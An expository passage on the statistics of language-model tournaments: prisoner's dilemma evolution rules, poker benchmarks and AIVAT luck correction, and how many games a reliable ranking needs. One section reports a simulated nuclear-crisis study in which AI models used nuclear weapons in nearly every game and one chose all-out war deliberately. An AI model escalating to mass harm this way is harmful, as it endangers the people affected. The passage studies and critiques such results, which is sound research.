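Two of the tournaments were nearly repeats of each other. The advanced 10% tournament and the one with mutation used the same models, prompt and chance of ending, and both began with the same 24 agents. After the first phase, one tournament had four copies of the Bayesian strategy and two of Gemini, while the other had two copies of the Bayesian strategy and three of Gemini. Mutation replaces one agent at a time, so it can't explain all the differences between the two pools, and the rest must be due to chance.

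In the tournament with mutation, Gemini kept its third copy to the end, while OpenAI's model finished with two. (The paper's text gives the final count as 4 to 2, but its table gives 3 to 2.) Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as further evidence that Gemini adapts better to a noisy environment. But Gemini gained that copy from the first phase, when the pool was still the same as in the tournament without mutation.

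They also write that the basic OpenAI model declined in the 25% tournament because it was too cooperative, but the table shows that it had two copies throughout. The only strategy to lose a copy was Prober, which opens with cooperate, defect, cooperate.

### How the reproduction rule magnifies chance

A strategy's fitness F is its average score per move in a phase. The number of copies in the next phase is

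N_next = N × (F / F̄)², rounded to the nearest whole number

where N is the present number of copies and F̄ is the average fitness of the strategies in the pool. A strategy with two copies and a relative fitness F/F̄ of 1.12 gets 2 × 1.12² = 2.51, which rounds up to three. At 1.11 it gets 2.46 and stays at two.

If the average fitness is 2.5 points, this difference of 0.01 amounts to about 11 points over the roughly 440 moves that two copies make in a phase of the 10% tournament. A single match can account for that, since a player earns 20 points less from ten rounds of mutual defection than from ten rounds of mutual cooperation. One stray defection may be enough to start a run of mutual defection.

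The rounded numbers don't always add up to 24. If the total is too low, the rule fills all the vacancies with copies of the highest-scoring strategy, even if it leads by a fraction of a point. If the total is too high, the rule removes copies of the lowest-scoring strategy, and moves on to the next lowest only after the first is extinct.

Tit for tat, GRIM, Gradual and win-stay, lose-shift all cooperate in the first round and copy the opponent's first move in the second. Only one match in 16 reached a third round in the 75% tournament, so the four strategies played almost identically there. Yet Gradual was extinct after one phase, while the other three still had two copies each. Gemini and suspicious tit for tat, which is tit for tat with an opening defection, had grown to four copies each. If the other ten strategies had all rounded to two copies, the total would have been 28, and removing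 four agents would have eliminated the two lowest scorers. The two strategies that disappeared were Gradual and Prober. A phase later, tit for tat was also extinct, but GRIM still had two copies.

An early accident also changes the later phases. When the Bayesian strategy doubled to four copies in the advanced 10% tournament, every other agent had to play it four times in the next phase instead of twice. Further growth also became easier, because a strategy with two copies needs to score 12% above average to gain another by rounding, but one with six needs only 4%. The Bayesian strategy later grew to five, six and finally seven copies.

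The same rounding can also hide real differences in fitness. A strategy with two copies stays at two if its fitness is between 13% below average and 12% above. In the advanced 25% tournament, no strategy gained or lost a copy in any phase, and Payne and Alloui-Cros call 25% an "Equilibrium Sweet Spot". If each strategy had started with four copies, a fitness 7% below or above average would have changed its count, so the pool might not have looked stable. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of groups of language models, notes that population size affects both which agents meet and how one type takes over.

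Gemini's victory over OpenAI's model in the 75% tournament is the most convincing of these results, because simple arithmetic predicts it. In a match that lasts 1.33 rounds on average, a player that always defects earns 5.33 points against tit for tat, and one that always cooperates earns 4. Against a player that always defects, the defector earns 1.33 points and the cooperator earns none. Gemini cooperated on 2.2% of its moves and OpenAI's model on 95.7%. Their average scores of 2.207 and 2.171 points a move are not directly comparable, because they faced different pools of opponents. OpenAI's model was eliminated before the last three phases, while Gemini went on to play mostly against other defectors, where it earned about 1 point a move.

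### Running the evolution many times

Simulated evolution takes much less computation to repeat if the models write strategies in advance instead of choosing every move. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had each of four models write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which the same model or another from the same company turned into programs. Agents with these three attitudes then competed in a population of 12 until only one attitude was left. Zúñiga Bolívar ran this simulation 500 times for each condition.

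With 100 runs, one model's cooperative agents appeared to do better when moves could flip at random. This effect disappeared with 500 runs, which reduced the standard error of a percentage from about 5 points to 2.2. But all 500 runs used the same 75 strategies, and the model might have written different ones if asked again. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges that the results apply only to those strategies.

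The results are also a reason not to attribute a style of play to a company, because which of two Google models looked more aggressive depended on the prompt. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers and the prompt used the language of game theory, aggressive agents took over in 2% of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the prompt instead described a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, they took over in 24% of runs with Flash and 19% with Pro.

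### Twenty seeds for each pairing

Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered language models in a tournament with 240 classic strategies and played every pairing with 20 different seeds. The games either lasted 50 rounds, which the players knew, or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. In each format, each model played 240 × 20 = 4,800 games against the classic strategies.

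Averaging over 20 independent games largely fixes the problem of chance. The standard error is less than a quarter of a single game's, and the spread between seeds shows how much luck matters. There is also no reproduction rule, so a lucky game can't give an agent an extra copy.

Varying the seed doesn't show how much the result depends on the prompt. Singh and colleagues tried several prompts in a pilot study and kept the one with the most consistent results. This makes the tournament less noisy but leaves out any variation the rejected prompts would have produced. The result could also depend on the choice of opponents, because the 240 strategies are just the ones researchers happened to invent and collect.

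Singh and colleagues conclude that the models match or beat the best classic strategies, including tit for tat. But they mainly report games won and the difference in score between the two players, and tit for tat never comes out ahead of its opponent on either measure. Beating it on these measures is therefore weak evidence of a higher point total. The comparison with people is weaker still, since it had only ten participants. Singh and colleagues also contradict themselves about its result, writing in the abstract that the models rival or surpass human adaptability and in their list of contributions that the models are worse.

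### A change of wording

The prompt mattered far more than the random seed in Ye, Cao and colleagues' *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026). They gave a model the same strategic persona in different formats and had two copies of it play each other for ten rounds, with 30 runs per format. GPT-5.2 cooperated on 98.2% of its moves with a plain version of the persona and on 23.0% with a more descriptive one. The 95% interval for the difference is 62 to 88 percentage points. By comparison, the advanced OpenAI and Gemini models differed by only 2.4 points in Payne and Alloui-Cros's 10% tournament.

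The largest difference between formats was 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8 for DeepSeek V3.2, so a new format could also change the order of the models. Results also depended on the opponent. Changing GPT-5.2's persona from plain to descriptive shifted its cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Ye and colleagues correctly treat the whole run as the unit of analysis, but more runs with the plain persona would not have shown how the descriptive one affects cooperation.

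### Simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, put three newer models in charge of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

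At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's announcement of the study, led with a figure of 95% for threats of nuclear strikes. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes the alarming headlines that such experiments have produced. Twenty-one games are enough to show that nuclear use is common in this simulation, since the Wilson interval runs from 77% to 99%. But the rules reward it, because the side that escalates further gains territory, and a large enough lead in territory wins the game. The result doesn't show how often the models would use nuclear weapons under rules that punished escalation.

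Payne also reports a "clear performance hierarchy", but the 21 games don't support one. Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, GPT-5.2 won 6 and Gemini won 4. The Wilson intervals for the win rates are 39% to 86% for Claude and 14% to 61% for Gemini. Claude beat Gemini 5–1, but two equally good players would produce a result at least that lopsided 22% of the time.

Claude won all three games against GPT-5.2 in scenarios without a deadline and lost all three in scenarios with one. If three wins for each model were distributed at random over the six games, a complete split like this, in either direction, would occur one time in ten. The moves are stronger evidence that GPT-5.2 played differently in the two sets of scenarios. Its highest action in a game was between 125 and 450 on Payne's scale of escalation in the scenarios without a deadline, and between 450 and 1,000 in those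 with one.

The reason may be the type of crisis rather than the deadline. The scenarios with deadlines involved different crises, such as a threat to the regime's survival or fear of a first strike, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the two effects. Playing each crisis both with and without a deadline would separate them. The wording could matter as well. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions.

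Claims about rare events have the least support. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times it had chosen a lower level and the simulation's accident rule raised it. This rule gives each nuclear action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming a more extreme one. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, but only once. No model made a concession, which Payne finds alarming. With only 21 games, however, the true share of games with a concession could be as high as 13%.

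Payne writes that the tournament is large enough to identify major patterns but not for "robust statistical confidence for all findings". He adds that the scenarios are a small sample of possible crises and that newer models may behave differently. He nevertheless sees striking parallels with how the companies' models played in the 2025 tournaments. The parallel is doubtful for OpenAI, because its 2025 model hardly changed its play when matches became shorter, whereas GPT-5.2 changed the most of the three models between the scenarios with and without a deadline.

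## Poker between language models: separating skill from the cards

In October 2025, nine language models played no-limit Texas hold'em against one another for five days on PokerBattle.ai, a site by the developer Max Pavlov. OpenAI's o3 finished first, winning $36,691 in play money, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with $33,641. Both played 3,799 hands, according to SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results*.

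In this game each player holds two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear in three stages. Players bet before the first stage and after each one, and can bet all their chips at any time. Two players must put in money before the cards are dealt. The larger of these forced bets is called the big blind, and players usually quote their winnings in big blinds per 100 hands.

At PokerBattle the forced bets were $10 and $20. Van der Hoeven's *LLMs Sit Down at the Poker Table* describes how each model had a bankroll of $100,000 and bought in for $2,000, or 100 big blinds. Four nine-player tables ran at once, and the site topped up the stacks automatically. tbreak's *AI Bots Played Poker for 5 Days. Here’s Who Won* gives $100,000 as the starting stack, but that was the bankroll, and the difference matters because deeper stacks mean more luck.

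The gap between o3 and Claude was $3,050, or about 152 big blinds. If a player's result over 100 hands has a standard deviation of 100 big blinds, the standard error of one player's total over 3,799 hands is 100 × √37.99 = 616 big blinds, or $12,300. The standard error of the gap between two players at a table of nine is about 1.5 times as large, because both totals vary and each player's winnings come out of the others' stacks. o3 therefore led by 4 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% interval of about ±48, so the contest can't distinguish first place from second.

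Using the same standard deviation, o3's gain is about three standard errors above zero, so o3 probably had a real edge over this field. Meta's Llama 4 lost its whole bankroll, a result about eight standard errors below zero. The top three models won $99,128 between them, almost exactly what Llama lost. Van der Hoeven reports that the other models noticed Llama playing badly and tried to play more hands against it. The order at the top may therefore reflect which model won the most from Llama, and another model might have finished first without Llama.

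The models' reasoning logs are better evidence of how they play than the ranking is. The poker player Victoria Livschitz analysed the logs and considered the sample too small for firm conclusions about results but large enough to show habits. According to van der Hoeven, Livschitz found that the better models bet sensibly before the shared cards appeared. Later in the hand, some misread their own cards and then bet heavily on the mistake. They also rarely bluffed on purpose, although they often assumed their opponents did.

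### How much luck a hand contains

A standard deviation of 100 big blinds per 100 hands is realistic for a full table. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) analyses 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus played at a table with five human professionals. The standard error of Pluribus's average result was 0.088 big blinds per hand, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 88 big blinds per 100 hands.

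Results vary more in two-player games than at larger tables, since neither player can sit and wait for good cards. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) had a program play itself for a million hands with stacks of 100 big blinds, and the standard deviation was 13 big blinds a hand. Over 100 independent hands, the standard deviation of the total is √100 times as large, or 130 big blinds.

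Deeper stacks increase the variance because it depends on the square of the amount won or lost. In the two-player games studied in *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026), each player started every hand with 200 big blinds. A player lost a whole stack in 237 of the 71,439 hands, about one in 300. These hands alone contribute 237 × 200²/71,439 = 133 to the variance per hand, so the standard deviation is at least about 115 big blinds per 100 hands. With stacks half as deep, the same hands would have contributed a quarter as much.

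At PokerBattle, the models could win far more than their buy-in and then risk it all. In one hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro put in 500 big blinds with a pair of queens while o3 held a pair of aces. A loss of that size adds 500² = 250,000 to the sum of squared results, while the assumed standard deviation of 10 big blinds per hand implies a sum of only about 3,799 × 10² = 379,900 over the whole contest. The true standard error is therefore probably larger than 616 big blinds, at least for the models in such pots. The $10,000 that Gemini risked was more than three times o3's final lead over Claude.

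### More hands

The simplest way to reduce the error is to play more hands, but it shrinks only with the square root of the number of hands. If o3's true advantage over Claude was 4 big blinds per 100 hands, a 95% interval would exclude zero only after about 540,000 hands. That is 141 times the length of the contest, or almost two years of play at the same pace. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) paid between $0.07 and $0.30 a hand to run language models as poker players. At those prices, 540,000 hands would cost $38,000 to $160,000 per model.

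Contests with human players have the same problem. In 2015 the program Claudico lost to a team of professionals by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands. That is a huge margin in poker, yet Burch and colleagues describe the result as barely significant. They measured a standard deviation of 130 big blinds per 100 hands, which gives a standard error of 130/√800 = 4.6, about half the margin.

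Stopping a match as soon as the lead is significant can save money, but it produces false winners if the organiser checks an ordinary confidence interval after every hand. In *AV-AIVAT*, Li, Chen and Huang simulated 2,000 players whose true average result was zero. They checked a 95% interval after every hand from the 30th to the 5,000th, and it excluded zero at some point for 61% of the players. Half of these false findings came within the first 59 hands.

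A confidence sequence avoids the problem by using a series of wider intervals. In 95% of studies, every interval in the series should contain the true value, so the organiser can stop at any time. The practical version that Li, Chen and Huang recommend is only approximate, and in the same simulation it gave a false finding for 10.4% of players. The exact version needs a proven limit on how large a single result can be. Without one, an organiser should fix the number of hands in advance.

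### Duplicate play

Another remedy is duplicate play, the card-game version of mirrored play. Suppose A holds aces against B's kings and wins 100 big blinds. When they replay the deal with seats swapped, A holds the kings against B's aces and loses only 60. A gains 40 big blinds over the two hands, which can't be due to better cards because both players held the same ones.

The players' random choices still add luck, since one hand of the pair may end early while the other builds a large pot. The players also must not remember the first hand, or they would know which cards are coming. Each pair counts as one observation, so 1,000 hands provide only 500 observations.

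Softmax uses this method in OS Poker, where every entrant is a prompt that tells Claude how to play. Each pair of hands uses the same shuffled deck, and everyone starts every hand with the same stack, so an early win can't raise the stakes later. At six-player tables, everyone moves three seats for the second hand. Players who sat opposite each other get each other's cards, which makes the comparison between them fair. But each player plays from only two of the six positions, so some luck remains in comparisons with the other four players.

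A full correction at a larger table requires many more replays. For Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), ten models played 100-hand games with ten seeds and ten random seatings per seed, for a total of 10,000 hands. A new model replaces an existing one in some of these games and is dealt exactly the same cards. Results varied enough to need this, with one model finishing first in one seating and going out early in another.

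The correction in these games is weaker than in OS Poker because chips carry over from hand to hand and nobody can buy back in. After the first large pot, the same cards are worth different amounts in different replays, and a model that loses everything misses the rest of the game.

### AIVAT: subtracting the luck

AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, estimates how lucky a player was in each hand and subtracts the estimate from the result. In its simplest form, the corrected result is

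Y = X + Σ_h [ Σ_a p_h(a) v_h(a) − v_h(a_h) ]

X is what the player won or lost. The outer sum covers every point h where a card appeared or where a player acted using a strategy the evaluator knows. The known probability of outcome a at that point is p_h(a), and a_h is the outcome that occurred. The hand's estimated value to the player after outcome a is v_h(a). The bracket is the estimated value before the event minus the estimated value after it, so it's negative if the player got lucky.

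For example, suppose both players are all in for 50 big blinds with one card to come, and the first player wins with 33 of the 44 remaining cards, a probability of 3/4. With exact estimates, v is 50 after a good card and −50 after a bad one, so the value before the card is 3/4 × 50 − 1/4 × 50 = 25. A win becomes 50 + (25 − 50) = 25 and a loss becomes −50 + (25 + 50) = 25, so the card no longer affects the result.

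| Value estimates | v after a good card | v after a bad card | Corrected win | Corrected loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 0 | 50 | −50 | 25 |
| Exact | 50 | −50 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Rough | 10 | −30 | 40 | −20 | 25 |
| Backwards | −50 | 50 | 75 | −125 | 25 |

The average is 25 in every row, even when the estimates are backwards. Each outcome a occurs with probability p_h(a), so v_h(a_h) averages Σ_a p_h(a) v_h(a), and the bracket averages zero for any v. Poor estimates leave more luck in the results, and can even add some, but they don't favour either player.

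A program's decisions work the same way. If it bets 30% of the time with a certain hand and checks the other 70%, these probabilities replace 3/4 and 1/4. There is no correction for a player whose probabilities are unknown, such as a language model.

The full method of Burch and colleagues also replaces X with an average. The opponent can't see the program's private cards, so it would have acted identically if the program had held other cards and made the same bets. The evaluator can therefore average over all the cards that the program might have held:

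B = Σ_z π(z) u(z) / Σ_z π(z)

Here z is one possible version of the hand, u(z) is its result, and π(z) is the probability that the deal and the program's strategy would lead to it. The corrections also average over the possible cards.

In their million hands of self-play, correcting only for the cards reduced the standard deviation from 130 to 106 big blinds per 100 hands. The full method reduced it to 40. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it fell by a factor of (130/40)², or about ten. Their value estimates came from a very simplified version of poker. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports that the method worked even better with estimates from DeepStack, a much stronger program. In 15 runs with language models, Li, Chen and Huang found that variance fell by a median factor of 54.

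The proof assumes that the evaluator chose v without seeing the hands that v will correct. Kim and Sandholm showed what happens when this assumption fails by fitting v to the same Pluribus hands it corrected. With one choice of v, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other choices, they could make any given player appear to be either a winner or a loser. The evaluator can safely update v from earlier hands, as Li, Chen and Huang show, but must fix it before each new hand begins.

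The choice of scoring method can also change the conclusion drawn from an honest match. Pluribus lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands in actual chips, with a standard error of 8.8. After AIVAT correction, it won 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. Kim and Sandholm say this showed that Pluribus was superhuman. The evidence is fairly good but not overwhelming, because the corrected result passes a one-sided test but its two-sided 95% interval runs from −0.1 to 9.7.

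### The GTO Wizard benchmark

When two language models play each other, an evaluator usually doesn't know how likely either one was to choose each action, and can correct only for luck in the cards. This correction may help very little: when Kim and Sandholm applied an earlier cards-only method to the Pluribus hands, the standard error fell only from 8.8 to 8.5.

The GTO Wizard benchmark, which opened in 2026, solves this by having every model play the same program, GTO Wizard AI. The operators know the program's probabilities, so they can use the full AIVAT method, which they say cuts the number of hands needed about tenfold. Every hand is between two players with 200 big blinds each.

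In the benchmark's first results, GPT-5.4 won 29.1 big blinds per 100 hands from the program, more than any other model. Averaging over the cards that the program might have held reduces this to 5.5. GPT-5.4 had also gained an estimated 9.6 from lucky cards and another 13.8 from the program's random choices. Subtracting both leaves a loss of 17.8. Claude Opus 4.6 also won chips but lost about 20 after correction. Without the corrections, both models would have appeared to beat one of the strongest poker programs in the world.

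Li, Wang and Huang added newer models in April and May 2026. They tested each model with a standard prompt and with PokerSkill, a set of rules that poker experts wrote. PokerSkill's software reads the cards and the betting, gives the model the relevant advice, and restricts it to reasonable actions. The table shows the corrected results in big blinds per 100 hands, with one standard error.

| Player | Standard prompt | With PokerSkill |
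|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 ± 3.0 | |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | −17.8 ± 3.7 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| PokerSkill rules without a language model | | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

GPT-5.5 has the best result with either prompt. Its result improved by 7.5 with PokerSkill (95% interval about 1 to 14), so the rules very probably helped. Claude Opus 4.7 improved slightly more, but its interval of about −5 to 22 includes zero. GPT-5.5 with PokerSkill also did better than the rules alone, which suggests that the model contributed something beyond them.

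The order of the unaided models is still uncertain. GPT-5.5 leads GPT-5.3 by 2.8, with an interval of about ±8. But PokerBattle's interval for the gap between first and second place was about ±48, and these runs were not much longer. *PokerSkill* reports at least 5,000 hands for each of its own tests.

GTO Wizard beat Slumbot, the 2018 champion of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. That error is surprisingly large for so many hands. If it is one standard error, the standard deviation is 4.1 × √1,500 = 159 big blinds per 100 hands, so the figure probably comes from raw chip results. The margin is still nearly five standard errors.

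### What a fixed opponent measures

A single reference opponent has a weight of 1 in the score formula no matter who else enters, so nobody can improve a model's score by entering clones or helpers, and a weak entrant like Llama 4 can't decide the order. Researchers can also compare a model tested in March with one tested in May if the operators haven't changed the reference opponent in between.

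GTO Wizard approximates a Nash equilibrium and alternates seats with its opponent, so even a perfect player would score about zero against it. Folding every hand loses 65 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4o lost 61 and Grok 4 lost 60, each with a standard error of nearly 8, so their results were not statistically distinguishable from folding every hand.

The most important limitation is that an equilibrium player doesn't look for weaknesses in its opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy chooses each move a third of the time. A player that always chooses rock breaks even against it on average, but loses every round to anyone who notices. Poker is more demanding because many mistakes, though not all, lose money even to an equilibrium player. An equilibrium player bluffs just often enough that, with some hands, calling and folding are equally good. A model that always folds those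 hands loses nothing by doing so against an equilibrium player, but an opponent that adapts could bluff the model constantly.

The benchmark also doesn't measure how well a model exploits weak players, which was a large part of success at PokerBattle. One model might lose slightly more to GTO Wizard than another but win far more from a player like Llama 4. This matters in practice for PokerSkill, whose rules draw on equilibrium theory. The rules clearly help against GTO Wizard, but they might stop a model from taking advantage of unusual mistakes.

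*PokerSkill* also describes its models as outperforming Slumbot because they lose less to GTO Wizard, though Li, Wang and Huang acknowledge that the comparison is indirect. The Go programs that beat each other in a cycle showed that a better result against a third player doesn't guarantee a head-to-head win. Only a match between a PokerSkill model and Slumbot could determine which one beats the other.

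An organiser could also measure exploitation, while keeping most of the advantages, by adding a few fixed, weak programs. AIVAT needs a player whose strategy is known, even if that strategy is weak. Burch and colleagues tested this in Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker, with a weak player that called or raised at random. Using only that player's probabilities, they reduced the standard deviation by 48%, which cuts the number of hands needed by almost three quarters. The ranking would again depend on a choice of opponents, because the organiser would have to decide which weak programs to include and how much each should count, but that choice would be visible to everyone and wouldn't change with every new entrant.

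### A thousand hands per pairing

In most contests the models play one another, as in the poker tournament in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. Ohanian (2026), in *LLM Poker Arena*, ran a small contest with six models. Each pair played 1,000 hands, so every model played 5,000, and the experiment cost $234. Players who ran out of chips bought a new stack. The published profits imply that each new stack was 100 big blinds.

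| Model | Big blinds per 100 hands | Share of hands won | Rebuys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +143 | 54.3% | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +90 | 49.9% | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +87 | 38.6% | 43 |
| Grok 4.1 | +40 | 61.2% | 46 |
| Mistral Large | −42 | 35.7% | 54 |
| DeepSeek Chat | −318 | 63.9% | 164 |

Ohanian gives no confidence intervals and doesn't mention duplicate hands or any other correction for luck. If the standard deviation is 130, as in Burch and colleagues' self-play, a gap between two of these models has a 95% interval of about ±56, so GPT-5.2's lead of 54 over Claude falls just short of significance. The real interval is probably wider, because these models went broke 368 times in 15,000 hands. Those losses alone would imply a standard deviation of 157 if each was a full stack lost in a single hand. DeepSeek's last place is clear with either standard deviation, although it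 won the most hands.

Ohanian calls GPT-5.2 the clear winner, but also recommends 5,000 to 10,000 hands per pairing in future. With 10,000 hands, the interval would shrink from ±56 to about ±18. More hands wouldn't remove the effect of DeepSeek, which lost 158,979 chips. The four winning models gained 180,221 in total. Ohanian reports results by opponent only as shares of hands won, not chips, so readers can't recalculate the ranking without DeepSeek.

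Ohanian also compares GPT-5.2's result with the 5 to 10 big blinds per 100 hands that professionals aim for against human opponents. GPT-5.2's result is so large mostly because the other models played badly. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 each lost more than 15 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard.

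## Small arenas of 2026 and how many games a ranking needs

Another hand of poker costs an organiser less than a dollar, but many arenas for language models use long games and stop after a few dozen. *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) describes a battle royale held at OpenRouter, a service that gives access to several hundred models. Eleven models played 30 games in a row. In each game, all eleven moved around a two-dimensional map, collected weapons and fought until one was left. Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 games (43%), Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 5, and GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.6 won none.

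If the models were equally good, each would win about 1 game in 11, or 9%. The 95% Wilson interval for Grok's 13 wins in 30 games is 27% to 61%, far above 9%. The chance that any of eleven equal models would win 13 or more is below 1 in 100,000, so Grok was almost certainly better than average in this field.

The order below Grok is much less certain. An average entrant, with a 1-in-11 chance of winning each game, would win none of 30 games 6% of the time ((10/11)³⁰). Grok's 13 wins left 17 for the other ten models. If those ten were equally good and the 17 wins were split among them at random, three or more would finish without a win 18% of the time, and at least one would reach five wins about 20% of the time. The results therefore don't show that Claude was better than the three models that never won.

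These calculations treat the games as independent, but they weren't fully independent. Each model kept a persona file and a notes file, which it edited between games and read in the next one. If Grok found a good plan early, its later wins partly result from that one discovery. In the worst case, the whole series of 30 games counts as a single independent observation, and Liang ran only one series. Running several series, each starting with blank files, would show how much this matters.

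Liang also reports that Grok cost $0.97 per win and Claude $26.78, about 27 times as much. Most of that ratio is reliable, because Claude's total bill was about 11 times Grok's. The rest comes from Grok winning 13 games to Claude's 5, a result that could easily have been different. Ranking by kills would have put GPT-5.4 first with 38, although it won only two games.

### Telling two entrants apart

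The number of games needed depends mostly on how close the entrants are. Suppose A beats B with probability p, there are no draws, and an analyst tests whether p differs from 50%. The power of the test is the chance that it detects a difference that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. The required number of games is then about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The 1.96 sets the false-positive rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For p = 0.55, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.42)²/0.05², or about 780 games.

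| A's true win rate against B | Lead in Elo points | Games needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
| 60% | 70 | 190 |
| 70% | 147 | 47 |
| 80% | 241 | 19 |

Halving the gap between the favourite's win rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. A round robin of ten entrants has 45 pairings, so detecting a 55% favourite in each pairing would take about 35,000 games. If A and B never meet, and the analyst compares their win rates against a common field, each must play about 1,560 games to distinguish 55% from 50%, because both rates are uncertain.

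### Why large leagues need so many games

Ben-Naim and Hengartner's *How to Choose a Champion* calculates how the number of games needed to find the best entrant grows with the number of entrants, N. In the paper's model, the entrants have a fixed order of strength. The stronger entrant wins each game with probability p, and the weaker one wins with the upset probability q = 1 − p, however far apart they are in strength.

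The entrant ranked n is stronger than N − n of the others and weaker than n − 1. Against a random opponent, it therefore wins with probability

P_n = p − (2p − 1)(n − 1)/(N − 1)

The gap in win rate between neighbouring entrants narrows as the field grows. With q = 1/4 and ten entrants, the best wins 75% of its games and the second best 69.4%. With 100 entrants, the best still wins 75%, but the second best wins 74.5%.

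After t games each, the best entrant leads the nth by an average of (2p − 1)(n − 1)t/(N − 1) wins. Chance moves each total by an amount that grows like √t. The nth entrant can still finish first if its expected deficit is no larger than that, which is true for ranks up to about

n* ~ N/√t

where ~ means "grows in proportion to", ignoring constants. In a league where everyone meets once, t is about N, so roughly √N entrants stay in contention. To reduce n* to 1, each entrant has to play about N² games, and the whole league about N³.

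A preliminary round saves most of this effort. Suppose all N entrants play t games each and the top M go through to a final league. The best entrant is likely to qualify if n* is no larger than M, which requires t ~ (N/M)². The preliminary round then takes N × (N/M)² = N³/M² games and the final M³, for a total of

T ~ N³/M² + M³

A smaller final requires more games in the preliminary round, while a larger final takes more games itself. With N entrants and M finalists, the total grows most slowly when both stages take the same number of games, so M⁵ = N³ and M = N^(3/5). Each stage then takes about N^(9/5) games. For 100 entrants, that is 16 finalists and about 4,000 games in each stage, compared with a million games in a single league.

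In simulations with q = 1/4, Ben-Naim and Hengartner found that the best entrant won 70% of the time in both formats. With the preliminary round, the winner was among the top three entrants in 98% of cases. They report that, even with ten entrants, this format needs less than a tenth as many games as the full league. But its two stages take about 63 and 64 games, against 1,000 for the full league, so the reduction is closer to a factor of eight. A second preliminary round lowers the exponent from 9/5 to 27/19, or about 1.4. Other schedules extend this approach by choosing each pairing from the results so far.

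The N³ figure is the number of games needed to rank entrants by total wins. In this model, when q = 1/4, the best entrant wins 75% of its games against the second best, so about 29 direct games would be enough to tell them apart. In real tournaments, entrants ranked next to each other tend to be nearly even, so separating them by direct games also takes many games.

### Knockouts

A knockout needs the fewest games of any format that gives every entrant a chance to win. Each game eliminates one entrant, so a field of N needs N − 1 games. For 16 entrants that is 15 games, compared with 120 for a single round robin. But one loss eliminates even the best entrant, which has to win log₂ N games in a row. If it wins each game with probability p, it wins the tournament with probability p^(log₂ N). With 16 entrants and q = 1 − p = 0.4, the best entrant wins the tournament 0.6⁴ = 13% of the time, and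 the weakest still wins 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of the time.

*Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) compared this knockout with a league of the same 16 entrants. The top four were more likely to win the league than the knockout, and the reverse was true for the other twelve. As the number of entrants, N, grows, the weakest entrant's chance of winning falls exponentially in a league but only as a power of N in a knockout. Playing several games per tie reduces the role of luck. If each tie is the best of seven, which takes at most 105 games in total, a favourite with a 60% chance of winning each game goes through 71% of the time, and the best entrant wins the knockout 25% of the time.

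The best team can miss first place even in a long league. Ben-Naim and colleagues simulated a baseball league in which every team plays 162 games and the weaker team wins 44% of games. The best team finished first in only 31% of seasons.

The most important simplification is that the probability of an upset doesn't depend on the gap in strength, which Ben-Naim and colleagues call a very significant assumption. It makes knockouts look good when upsets are rare, because the best entrant beats even its closest rival with probability p. If p is above 0.71, the formulas imply that the best entrant's chance of winning the tournament falls more slowly with N in a knockout than in a single league. The model also has no draws, cycles or changes in strength over time. Its entrants have the same true order in every pool, so it describes the effect of chance but not opponent dependence. The formulas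 give only rates of growth, so an organiser can't use them to calculate exact numbers of games.

### Four larger designs

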